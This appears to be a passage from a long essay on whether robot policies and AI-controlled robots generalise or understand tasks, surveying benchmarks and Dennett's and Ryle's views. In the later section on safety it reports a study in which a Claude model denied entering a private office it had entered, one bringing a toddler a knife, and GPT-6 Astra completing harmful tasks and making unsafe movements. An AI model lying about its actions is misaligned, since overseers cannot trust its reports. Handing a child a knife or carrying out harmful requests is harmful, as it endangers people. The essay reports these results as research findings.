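Helix 2.5 had training data for every chore in its test. Physical Intelligence makes a stronger claim, that π0.7, the model introduced at the start, can combine familiar skills to perform a task it has not learned. The best-known example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* examines the dispute over what this example shows.

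The robot needed step-by-step coaching to complete the task. Physical Intelligence found only two training episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some recordings from DROID, a public dataset that used a different type of arm. The company calls these episodes "quite different" from what its robot did, but The Decoder points out that the arm in the DROID video opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. Those actions make up most of the task, with a bottle in place of the sweet potato.

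Recall and recombination are hard to separate in this case. The robot must open the drawer, pick up the potato, put it in and close the drawer. Repeating a recorded movement cannot be the whole explanation, because the DROID arm has a different shape and its commands would not fit the new robot. The model must at least have adapted what it learned from one body to another. But the experiments with lookup tables showed that a system that joins recorded segments can produce a path nobody demonstrated, so a new sequence is weak evidence that the policy knows what the steps are for.

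Coaching also limits what the success demonstrates, because a person decides that the drawer must open before the potato goes in, and the policy only has to carry out one short instruction at a time. Following those instructions is still an achievement, since the tests on LIBERO showed how often policies ignore a changed instruction. The success is evidence that the policy connects instructions to objects and actions, and that its separate skills work in a new setting. But without a person supplying the order of the steps, the policy failed to complete the task. Physical Intelligence can also use coached episodes to train a second, higher-level policy that issues the step-by-step instructions. The combined system can then perform the task unaided, but only after training on the correct order.

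Physical Intelligence concedes that it cannot be certain which tasks are new to the model, but replies that recombining familiar parts is what compositional generalisation means, and that in practice it doesn't matter whether a skill comes from generalisation or from similar recorded situations. That is reasonable for a customer who wants a potato cooked, but the difference matters for predicting where the robot will fail. If success depends on a few close matches in the data, the robot may fail on an appliance that opens in an unfamiliar way. If the model has learned how drawers, doors and lids work in general, the robot should be able to use many appliances that are absent from the data.

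The company could distinguish these possibilities by removing every air-fryer episode, retraining the model and repeating the coached trials. The success rate would then show whether the model had needed those episodes. However, retraining a large model to test one appliance is expensive, and the data would still contain related recordings of ovens and drawers.

Another result is harder to explain as recall. π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial UR5e arms in 80% of trials, although the company had no recordings of those arms folding anything. The company says this matches what experienced human operators achieved on their first attempts with the same arms. The model had plenty of folding data from other robots, but it had to produce new joint movements for these arms.

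### Tasks that the developer chooses

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concluded in a February 2026 review that most robot demonstrations show systems fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings. It advises against assuming that a skill transfers unless someone has explicitly shown that it does. The results for π0.5, π0.7 and Helix 2.5 do show transfer, but each company chose its own tasks and could have chosen ones that suited its data. Results on three chores, out of the hundreds that people do at home, also can't establish an average success rate for housework.

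Even an impressive long deployment may not test transfer. Market Business News reports that a Figure robot at a BMW factory in South Carolina moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about 1,250 operating hours in 2025. It retrieved the parts and positioned them for welding, behind additional safety barriers. The total shows sustained use under controlled conditions, but it gives no failure rate and provides little evidence about external shift.

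A count of the chores a robot completes in homes may include work done by people. The company 1X, for example, is taking orders for NEO, a household robot whose owners can schedule remote supervision by an expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. NEO's completion figures would combine the policy's successes with the operator's unless 1X reported them separately.

Independent testing would remove the developer's choice of tasks. RoboDojo lets a company test privately without handing over its model, because the policy runs on the company's server and controls the benchmark's robots remotely. To get a verified place on the leaderboard, the company has to release the trained model and its code. Neither arrangement reveals the pretraining data, which outsiders would need in order to judge whether a task was new to the policy.

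## When a system picks the right goal but cannot carry it out

In most of the failures so far, a robot moved competently towards the wrong object or place. A robot can also head for the right object but fail to carry out the task. For example, a robot asked for the cup moves its gripper to the cup and ignores the milk carton, but closes its fingers a centimetre too soon and lifts nothing. Both kinds of rollout lower the success rate equally, so telling them apart requires a separate measure of which object the robot was heading for.

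### Near the right object, but empty-handed

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, built such a measure into INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. They count a policy's intention as correct if the gripper ever comes within a small radius of the requested object. They also record whether the gripper grasps that object and whether the robot completes the task.

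π0, after fine-tuning on a large set of robot recordings called BridgeV2, had the correct intention in 84.5% of rollouts but completed only 30.4%. For Magma, a VLA that also trained on images and text, the figures were 85.4% and 21.6%. Fang and colleagues call this an intention-action gap. They conclude that pretraining on images and text gives a policy a general idea of what to do, but that this doesn't reliably turn into successful movement.

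However, the gap was already there without any shift. On the original tasks, π0 approached the right object in 99.0% of rollouts and completed 47.6%. Splitting the success rate into three factors shows what each change to the task adds:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{near}) \times P(\text{grasp}\mid\text{near}) \times P(\text{success}\mid\text{grasp}).$$

The table applies this to the fine-tuned π0's results, in per cent, assuming that every success involved a grasp. An example of an indirect description is "rabbit's favourite vegetable" for the carrot.

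| Condition | Came near the right object | Grasped it, once near | Finished, once grasped | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99.0 | 79 | 61 | 47.6 |
| New object to pick up | 93.8 | 68 | 77 | 49.3 |
| New destination | 100 | 66 | 37 | 24.4 |
| Indirect description | 89.5 | 51 | 58 | 26.4 |
| Indirect description and extra objects | 38.9 | 44 | 62 | 10.6 |

With a new destination, all of the drop in success came after the gripper had reached the right object. With an indirect description and extra objects, the gripper came near the right object less than half as often as on the original tasks, but the chance of finishing after a grasp stayed the same. The same policy can therefore fail in either way, depending on what changes. The conditions use different tasks, so only the large differences are informative.

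The split is still imperfect, because the intention measure covers only the object to be picked up. If the instruction is to put a carrot on a wheel and the policy doesn't recognise the wheel, the robot may grasp the carrot and carry it to the wrong place. This counts as poor execution, even though the policy failed to identify the goal. Fang and colleagues also found that when they changed only the destination, the rate of grasping the same object sometimes varied by up to 40%, although the grasp should have been identical.

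Some of the missed grasps may come from the test setup. The policies learned from recordings of real robots but controlled a simulated one in the tests. The simulator's designers matched it closely to real conditions, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains. Small differences in how objects look or slip could make a grasp fail without affecting the choice of object.

### Why other studies found the opposite

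Chavan and colleagues found that ACT often chose the wrong object among look-alikes, but when it chose the right one, it nearly always lifted it. Emukpere and colleagues concluded that policies can still grasp objects but fail to choose the right one, though their data only partly support this. These results seem to contradict INT-ACT, but differences in tasks and measures explain much of the conflict.

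The original INT-ACT scenes contain only the object and its destination, so a policy that ignored the instruction and reached for the only object small enough to lift would score 100% for intention. The scenes with look-alikes always included a wrong object to choose. Fang and colleagues got similar failures when they added alternatives. Policies rarely disturbed the wrong object when the researchers only reworded "carrot" or only added a spoon and a towel. They disturbed it much more often when the instruction said "rabbit's favourite vegetable" and a toy rabbit was on the table. Putting an orange next to the orange juice caused frequent wrong choices in every VLA.

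The intention measure is also lenient, since a rollout counts as correct even if the gripper only passes over the carrot on its way to the toy rabbit. Emukpere and colleagues used a stricter measure based on where the gripper finished.

Training probably matters too. ACT was trained on 100 demonstrations of picking up one object, so its movement was reliable. π0 was trained on a much broader set of recordings and had to grasp objects absent from BridgeV2. But neither study varied the training while keeping the tasks and the measure fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown. Pretraining on images and text doesn't guarantee that a policy will head for the right object. SpatialVLA, another VLA in INT-ACT, came near the right object in every rollout of the original tasks but in only 17.7% when both the object and the destination were new.

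### What robot training does to a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning on actions can erode the reasoning of the underlying vision-language model. When they changed only the verbs in the instructions, the rate of correct intention fell from 99.0% to 88.9% for π0 and from 100% to 52.1% for SpatialVLA. Adding a phrase such as "not the towel" lowered π0's rate from 95.9% to 71.9%. Yet PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying π0, could answer simple questions about such instructions and objects before any robot training.

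They then fine-tuned another copy of π0 with paraphrased instructions. New verbs no longer affected how often it moved toward the right object, but they still lowered its rate of completing the task from 56.6% to 45.1%.

This evidence doesn't establish that the knowledge was lost, because PaliGemma answered in words while π0 had to move an arm. Asking the model the same questions after robot training would test this directly. The knowledge may also survive without affecting what the arm does. Jiang and colleagues, for example, could read the requested object from a policy's internal activity while the arm reached for a different one.

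A version of π0 trained on BridgeV2 directly from PaliGemma completed 48.9% of rollouts, compared with 30.4% for a version first trained on π0's larger robot dataset. The better result with less robot training is consistent with erosion. But the first version also did better on the original tasks, at 68.1% against 47.6%, so it may have just learned BridgeV2 more thoroughly.

### A chat model at the controls

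General-purpose language models that haven't been fine-tuned on robot actions can't have lost knowledge that way. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several such models, mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude, on kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO. Each model received camera images and force readings from the gripper, then chose the next movement of a simulated arm. It had to locate the objects from the images.

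The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview completed the most. Newer models generally got further than older ones before failing, reaching and grasping the object more often. But Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Claude Opus 4.6, even though it finished more tasks.

Much of the difficulty seems to be in locating an object after recognising it. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor that they could place on the gripper camera's image to identify the object at that point and get its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference. The model could evidently make better use of an exact distance than of a picture containing the same information. Calling its original failures "poor execution" would hide this difficulty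 with locating objects.

The same weakness appeared on a real four-legged robot that Opus 4.6 controlled through a pretrained walking policy. The model correctly identified a small bin in the robot's path but reasoned that it was out of the way because it was to the left of a crosshair on the image. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

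In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that turned out to be far better at controlling robot arms. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it 50 times on each of the 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks. At every turn, Astra received three camera images and the state of both arms, then either gave up or set a target position for one or both grippers. Software with no learned components turned each target into joint movements.

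Astra succeeded in 22.5% of trials on average and ranked above all 40 specialised policies on the public leaderboard as of 10 September. Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, succeeded in 0.9% and 1.9% with the same controls, so the software does not explain Astra's higher rate. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of Astra and DM0.5, the best specialised policy.

| Group of tasks | Astra | DM0.5 |
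|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Long tasks | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Open | 31.0 | 2.1 |

Astra's biggest advantage is on the "Open" tasks, which Chen and colleagues designed around unfamiliar goals. No specialised policy exceeded 4.5% on them. Astra aligned blocks in 50% of trials and solved an equation in 40%, while no specialised policy succeeded at either.

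Astra did much worse where the movement was hard. In a tile game, it picked the tile that matched its opponent's move but completed none of its 50 attempts, while the best specialised policy completed 90%. When building a tower, it succeeded in 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. In one attempt, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

Zhang and colleagues caution that the low precision may not come from a lack of physical knowledge. Astra received no depth measurements, and it could act only by setting a target and waiting, which may not suit tasks that need continuous contact. However, the comparison also favours Astra because it received a description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised policies did not. The researchers also couldn't rule out that Astra's training data included material related to the benchmark.

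Showing Astra how to do a task did not help. Over 340 matched trials, its success rate was 22.9% without a demonstration, 17.9% with a demonstration given as images and gripper positions, and 12.9% with one given as text. On the 15 tasks it had never completed in those trials, it succeeded in only two of 150 attempts with the image demonstration. Astra may already have known what to do but lacked the precision to do it, or it may have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new scene. *VICTR* (2026), a paper on giving policies demonstrations while they run, reports similar results from a pilot study. Astra always identified the relevant objects and their roles, but demonstrations helped it less than they helped π0.5, and physical execution remained the bottleneck.

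Astra can sometimes notice and correct its own errors, which is part of the fourth test of understanding. Zhang and colleagues interfered with the robot in eight scenes where Astra had previously picked up the right object. When they shifted every movement by an average of 10 centimetres in a random direction, Astra still succeeded in three. When they reversed the coordinate axes, it succeeded in four. In one of these, the wrist camera showed the near edge of the table. Astra then wrote that it had confused forwards and backwards, and it moved the arm back. The controls displayed the reversed limits, which may have given it a clue. No specialised policy faced the same disturbances, so the test doesn't show that Astra recovers better than they do.

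On real arms, the team stopped the official test after Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Astra fully succeeded in only one of the 33 trials they kept, which are not a representative sample. It did better on tasks set by Robocurve, a company that tests robot models with harmful requests, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and the VLA MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71. Robocurve recorded refusals separately from failed attempts, so MolmoAct2's failures can't be mistaken for caution.

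### Safe in words, unsafe in the kitchen

A model's answers in text can be a poor guide to what it does with a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely and honestly in text, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations when it controlled the robot.

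Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the results don't estimate how often a household robot would do this. They attribute many of the failures to the models misunderstanding their surroundings. In a written scenario, the model is told that the person is a toddler and the object is a knife. A robot controller has to work this out from what the robot senses, then connect it to a request that may sound harmless. The model may have a rule about knives and toddlers but never apply it, because it hasn't recognised that the situation calls for it.

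Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations in which it knew or suspected that it had. The relevant fact was available to the model, and it still behaved differently from the way it did in text, so misperception doesn't explain everything. Both results weaken inferences like the one from PaliGemma's answers to what π0 ought to be able to do. A correct answer shows that a model can use knowledge when a question brings it up, but to act on that knowledge, the model must recognise the situation unprompted.

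### A slow reasoner with a fast policy

An obvious approach is to combine a system that is good at choosing goals with another that is good at moving. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces this approach to SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into short steps and separate software carried them out.

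Berman and colleagues tested a closer form of cooperation, in which a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement and a language model could accept, change or replace it. The combination did far better than the language models alone, but on the standard LIBERO tasks it always did worse than MolmoAct alone. Among the language models, Mythos Preview did worse than two older ones because it overrode good proposals too often.

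A simple calculation shows why interference is expensive. Let $p$ be the learned policy's chance of completing a task and $q$ the reasoner's chance when it controls the arm directly. If the reasoner takes over in a fraction $r$ of rollouts, without regard to whether the policy needs help, the success rate is

$$(1-r)\,p + r\,q.$$

With $p = 0.95$, $q = 0.055$ and $r = 0.2$, success falls from 95% to about 77%. Taking over helps only where $q$ is greater than $p$, so a reasoner with poor control of the arm has to be very good at recognising when the policy is about to fail. The formula is a simplification, since a real supervisor can correct one movement and hand control back.

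The benefit should therefore appear on tasks the policy can't do. Berman and colleagues created three tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Several language models had some success supervising it, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often on these tasks as on the familiar ones, which suggests that they deferred whether or not the proposals were good. Newer Claude models deferred less when the proposals were bad.

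Astra's results on RoboDojo suggest a larger possible gain, because its strengths differ so much from those of the specialised policies. If Astra had handled the generalisation and Open tasks and DM0.5 the other three groups, the combined average success rate would have been about 29%, compared with 22.5% and 19.3% separately. This choice uses hindsight, and a real system would have to choose between the two before seeing the result.

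The Galbot Team (2026) tested combinations in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. Astra corrected the choice of target and moved the gripper into position, and then π0.5 took over. This succeeded in 48% of trials on a subset of RoboDojo, which can't be compared with Astra's 22.5% on the full set. A combined system for a many-fingered hand succeeded in five of ten trials, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. When Astra controlled the fingers directly, it had trouble coordinating their contact with the object.

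Speed is another reason to keep a fast policy. Williams reports that Astra, which briefly held first place on RoboDojo, pauses for seconds at a time between movements. In one of the Galbot Team's simulations, 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, at an average of 39.86 seconds each. That is nearly 2.8 hours of computation, and the simulator had to pause the physics during it to keep the robot from falling. Physics can't be paused for a real robot, so a cup that starts to slip could fall before the next call finishes.

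The division of labour also depends on what commands the reasoner can give. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra does worse when it sets joint angles than when it sets gripper positions, and recommends leaving precise execution to lower-level controllers. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that a single large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on board, so a robot would still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed.

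## Whether these failures show a lack of understanding

Suppose one robot identifies the right cup but drops it, and another carries an empty gripper to the basket. Both have failed, but many people would say that only the second had no idea what it was doing. Roboticists also disagree about such failures, partly over what a failure can prove. Fei and colleagues took their LIBERO-Plus results as a sign that policies had not learned what the task requires, while Fang and colleagues wrote only of a gap between intention and action.

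### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument from failure to a lack of understanding has four premises.

1. A policy that understood its task would follow the object's actual position, obey a changed instruction, recombine familiar parts, and register that the task is impossible or going wrong.
2. Policies that succeed reliably in familiar conditions fail these tests.
3. Only a lack of understanding explains the failures.
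4. Whatever a policy lacks when conditions change, it also lacked while it was succeeding.

The conclusion is that these policies succeed in familiar conditions without understanding what they are doing.

Not every policy fails every test. When the target had moved in LIBERO-PRO, SmolVLA never succeeded, but π0.5 succeeded in almost a third of rollouts. In MESA, π0.5 completed nearly half of the new combinations. The failures can therefore support a conclusion about one policy and one kind of change, but not about learned policies in general.

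Some abilities work only in certain conditions, so the last premise can be false even though the network has the same weights before and after the change. Someone who can't recognise a friend in fog may still recognise them in daylight, and a policy that fails to locate a cup when the camera tilts may have located it properly while the camera was straight. Failures are more informative when they follow a rule. If the gripper misses in random directions, it is hard to infer much about how the policy used to succeed. If it returns to the cup's old position every time, the policy was probably relying on that position all along, which worked as long as nobody moved the cup.

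### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that animals and machines often do things well without understanding them, which he called competence without comprehension. In *Darwin's “Strange Inversion of Reasoning”* (2009), he credits Darwin and Turing with versions of the same discovery. Darwin showed that natural selection can produce excellent designs even though nothing in the process knows how to make them. In Turing's day, "computers" were people, many of them with mathematics degrees. Turing realised that the job didn't require knowing what arithmetic is, because a machine can calculate perfectly by responding to the symbols in front of it and its own current state.

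Dennett's example from nature is the cuckoo chick, which gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest but doesn't need to know why this helps. In robotics, the clearest example is Grachev and colleagues' lookup table, which did well on LIBERO by averaging stored movements. Its success alone shows that a robot can do these tasks without understanding them, so no failure is needed as evidence.

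Dennett's 2017 book turned this idea into a rule against attributing comprehension when competence alone can explain a behaviour. Clatterbuck (2018) quotes and examines the rule in *Dennett’s Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*. In reply, Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, recommends treating the lack of human-level comprehension as the null hypothesis until evidence overturns it. As a default, the rule would justify withholding the word "understanding" from a policy, but it wouldn't show that the policy lacks understanding.

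Taken literally, the rule would also exclude too much. Engineers can always describe a network's behaviour as multiplications and additions, and a biologist could in principle describe a brain as interacting cells, in both cases without mentioning comprehension. The rule is more useful for choosing between explanations at the same level, such as "the policy goes to a remembered place" and "the policy locates the cup".

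Clatterbuck points out that such rules depend on strong assumptions about what kinds of mind exist. Dennett distinguishes four kinds. Darwinian creatures have fixed responses, Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error, and Popperian creatures try out actions in an internal model before acting. Gregorian creatures can also think about which of their models to use, and Dennett believes that only humans are fully Gregorian. A policy trained by reinforcement learning resembles a Skinnerian creature during training and a Darwinian one after engineers fix its weights. A policy that predicts future video would count as Popperian only if it used the predictions to choose between actions.

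Even choosing actions by predicting their outcomes might not require comprehension. Dennett holds that a creature can use an internal model without comprehending it. Clatterbuck asks what, without comprehension, selects among the model's outputs before the creature has acted. In a robot, engineers could supply a program that scores the predicted outcomes. The robot would then evaluate actions before taking them, although the program would understand no more than Turing's machine does.

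### Comprehension in degrees

Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees. In his 2009 paper, he treats machines that can discriminate, predict and analyse as cases of partial comprehension. He argues that as their competence grows, it becomes less convincing to insist that they comprehend nothing. Living cells depend on proteins that understand nothing, and he sees no reason why comprehension should be the one ability that can't be built from such parts. In a talk for Big Think, he described comprehension as an effect of many competences, though people usually take it to be their source.

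Dennett applied the same view to people. In his reply to Clatterbuck, he calls human comprehension "partial and variable". *Comment on “Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?”* (Dennett, 2020) contrasts students who understand a technique deeply with others who use it fluently but understand it only dimly. It also ties comprehension to the practices of explaining and persuading. A policy that can only output arm movements would score very low by that standard, however well it handled a cup that had been moved.

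One of Dennett's intermediate cases is close to a shortcut. A rat can learn from a single bad experience to avoid a food by its smell. Dennett calls this "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model", because an experimenter can easily trick a rat that relies on smell. The rat is still better off than one that needs several bad meals to learn. Similarly, a policy that uses the blue plate to find the cup has learned something useful, as long as the plate still indicates where the cup is.

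If comprehension comes in degrees, the argument's conclusion is too simple. In LIBERO-Goal, for example, π0.5 reliably went to an object that Zhang and colleagues had moved a short way, but seldom to one they had moved much further. The policy has part of the competence that the first test measures, and reporting how much it has is more informative than deciding whether it understands.

Some philosophers reject this gradual picture. Dennett names John Searle and Roger Penrose as the best-known defenders of the view that some aspects of human minds will always be beyond any computing machine. If those aspects include understanding, a policy could pass all four tests and still lack it, so the failures would be irrelevant to whether it understands.

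### The wasp and the cricket

Dennett often illustrated mindless competence with a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The usual version comes from a 1963 book by an engineer named Wooldridge. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. One experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and she never pulled it straight in.

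Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that Wooldridge's version omits the contrary evidence. The naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also found wasps of the same species in another colony that dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on several days. In the first test, she repeated her routine four times, then dragged the prey straight in when they moved it a fifth time. The next day she took it in after they had moved it four times, and on the last day she repeated the routine seven times before dragging it in. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his likely source described it immediately after Fabre's.

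In the most extensive test that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time. Ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards from the wrong position. Some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow. Another species inspects several nests and adjusts how many caterpillars it brings to each one, even the next day, so rigid behaviour in one step is poor evidence about the rest of an animal's abilities.

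The evidence on robots is better than the popular version of the *Sphex* story in that it includes measured rates. The LIBERO-PRO examples of an arm reaching for a missing bottle are individual cases, but other teams have measured how often arms go to the wrong object. However, one policy cannot represent all policies, just as Fabre's first colony could not represent all wasps. Keijzer suggests that the *Sphex* anecdote appeals to people partly because they automatically sort things into agents and non-agents. A video of a robot closing its gripper on air may be persuasive for the same reason.

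The wasps that broke out of the loop must also have retained some trace of their earlier attempts, because they could not tell from the cricket's new position alone that it had moved before. Many policies receive only the current images and joint positions. If an experimenter restores the scene exactly, a deterministic policy of this kind will make the same movement on the fortieth attempt as on the first. The repetition then results from its designers' choice of inputs.

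### When something else gets in the way

Psychologists often have to decide whether a subject failed because it lacked knowledge or because something kept it from using knowledge it had. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Dennett uses "competence" to mean the ability to do something, which is closer to Firestone's "performance".

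Firestone's examples show that applying the distinction can either reveal a hidden ability or support the conclusion that it is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but the cause may be poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that appeared to float without support than at supported objects, which suggests that they did expect unsupported things to fall. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to talk, possibly because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with sign language. He learned some words but not the grammar, which strengthened the case that he lacked the underlying ability.

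The same procedure works for robots. Researchers can remove the suspected obstacle and repeat the test. For instance, if they measure which object the gripper approaches, the robot doesn't have to grasp it successfully. In RoboDojo, human experts succeeded with the same arms, which ruled out the hardware as the obstacle.

Limited outputs can make a system look more foolish than it is. Firestone describes image-recognition networks that labelled meaningless patterns as familiar things, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed list, and when people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance. A robot policy has a similar restriction. When the diffusion policy of He and colleagues was shown a cat in place of one camera view, it could only output an arm movement.

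The objection that a failure reflects the robot's camera, motors or available outputs, and not a lack of understanding, is much weaker when an arm moves smoothly to the wrong object. If both objects are visible and within reach, and the arm can pick up either, none of those limits explains the choice. A defender of the policy could reply that a linear probe can read the requested object from the network's internal activity. But this is weaker evidence than a baby's stare, which psychologists use to infer what the baby expects, because the stare is the baby's own behaviour, while a probe trained by researchers may pick up information that the policy never uses.

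Firestone accepts that some failures remain after a fair test. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. The networks chose between the same two labels as people did, and giving them human limitations would hardly have helped. Firestone concludes that this difference between people and those networks is probably deep.

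### Training that made the instruction redundant

A policy may also ignore an instruction because its training never required it to do otherwise. In LIBERO-Object, every scene comes with one task, so anyone who knows the scene $s$ already knows the instruction $\ell$. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(a;\ell \mid s) = 0,$$

which means that once the policy has identified the scene, the instruction gives no further information about the demonstrator's action $a$. The lowest loss it can reach is the same with or without the instruction. The same objection applies to the test with the missing cup.

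Firestone describes a precedent from image recognition. When shown a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, many networks labelled it an elephant, and some researchers took this to show a basic difference from human vision. Others then built a training set in which texture no longer identified the object. Networks trained on it learned to use shape, so the earlier networks had probably been capable of using shape too, but their training had not required it.

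Engineers can repeat that experiment with robots by recording several tasks in the same scene. The results so far are mixed. π0.5 learned to tell instructions apart in LIBERO-Goal but mostly failed to in LangGap.

The objection separates the claim that a kind of model can't learn to use instructions from the claim that this particular policy doesn't use them. The policy's failure is no evidence for the first claim if its training made the instruction redundant. But if it takes the cup whatever the user says, its behaviour doesn't depend on understanding the request, regardless of how training produced that behaviour.

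The excuse also applies better to some policies than to others. A policy trained from scratch on a single task has no opportunity to learn what "milk carton" means. A VLA's pretraining data includes images of cartons and the word for them, and developers hope that this knowledge will carry over. A person would still pass the milk when asked, even after putting the same cup in a basket fifty times.

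### People miss at first too

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argues in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that success alone is not enough for skill. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks perfectly, but nobody calls them intelligent. A skilled person is also "ready to detect and correct lapses", and learns from successes and from other people's examples. By this standard, a policy that reliably grasps the cup in familiar conditions may still lack skill.

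Ryle argued that people can act skilfully without first thinking through a rule. If every intelligent act needed an intelligent act of planning first, the planning would need its own planning, and nobody could begin. On his account, a policy's lack of explicit reasoning is therefore not evidence that it lacks intelligence, and how it responds to its mistakes is more relevant.

Ryle's account of skill doesn't require success in all conditions. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, explain his contrast between a habit, in which each performance copies the last, and a skill, which prepares a person for "variable calls within certain ranges". A child who can only recite the multiplication tables has barely begun to learn them, while one who can work out how many toes there are in a room with six people has learned to apply them. Ryle also thought that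 a person who can tie a clove hitch uses the same knowledge to spot a pupil's mistake. A policy with only motor outputs has no way to show that it can spot mistakes.

People's movements also go wrong when conditions change. Prism goggles, a standard tool in research on movement, shift everything the wearer sees to one side. A shift of ten degrees displaces a target half a metre away by almost 9 centimetres, and a quick first reach misses by a similar distance. If wearers can see where their hand lands, their later reaches get closer. A simple model of this improvement is

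$$e_{n+1} = (1-b)\,e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is the error on reach $n$ and $b$ the fraction that the wearer corrects each time. If $b$ were 0.2, an error of 8.8 centimetres would shrink to 0.9 after ten corrections.

For a policy with fixed weights and no memory of earlier rollouts, $b$ is zero from one rollout to the next. If a tilted camera makes the policy miss by 9 centimetres today, it will miss by about the same distance after a thousand attempts. It may still correct itself within a rollout if the wrist camera shows the miss. So the first miss matters less than what happens after it, and a fair comparison would give both the person and the robot feedback and several attempts. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the bias of measuring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. An example would be assuming that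 a person wearing prism goggles would hit the target on the first reach.

Adapting is not the same as understanding, however. When wearers take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction for a while, even though they know the goggles are gone. Much of the correction therefore doesn't depend on what they know. This correction is competence without comprehension, even though the wearer also understands the situation and could warn the next wearer.

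A robot can show something like the ability to correct a mistake, or the ability to describe one, without showing both. Liu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning policy recovered from failed grasps but could not have said what had gone wrong. In one trial with reversed controls, GPT-6 Astra described its error, though a clue in the display may have helped.

### Whether coverage is enough

A rival view is that "understanding" adds nothing to an account of which situations the training data covers. Physical Intelligence's defence of π0.7 comes close to it, in treating the source of a skill as unimportant in practice. In its simplest form, the view holds that

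$$P(\text{success} \mid x) = f\big(d(x, D)\big),$$

where $d(x,D)$ is the distance between a new situation $x$ and the training data $D$, and $f$ falls as the distance grows. A policy that passed all four tests would simply have had broad enough data. The same might be true of people, who have had years of varied experience by the time anyone asks them to put a cup in a basket.

Several results support this view. Recording in more places usually helps more than recording again in the same place, and Majumdar and colleagues predicted success rates fairly well from distance alone. But to predict behaviour from distance, we also need to know which features the policy uses. De Haan and colleagues trained two driving networks on the same recordings, and only the one whose images left out the dashboard drove well.

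A supporter could reply that hiding the dashboard changes the distances, because two scenes that differ only in the brake light become identical. That is true, but the explanation then depends mostly on the choice of distance measure. A measure that ignored the brake light and the colour of the table, and gave great weight to a pedestrian or a cup, would predict success much better than one that compared pixels. It would also capture which differences matter, which is much of what people mean by understanding the task. Dennett's position lies between the two views, since he sees comprehension as the product of many competences but still thinks it worth distinguishing from them.

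The views make different predictions about a lesson that a policy learns in one task and needs in another. Suppose a policy has learned to put plain cups in a basket and in a drawer, always lifting them by the rim. Engineers then add recordings that show only the basket task, using cups with a yellow band. These cups have loose rims, so the demonstrator grips them round the body. A user now tells the robot to put a yellow-banded cup in the drawer.

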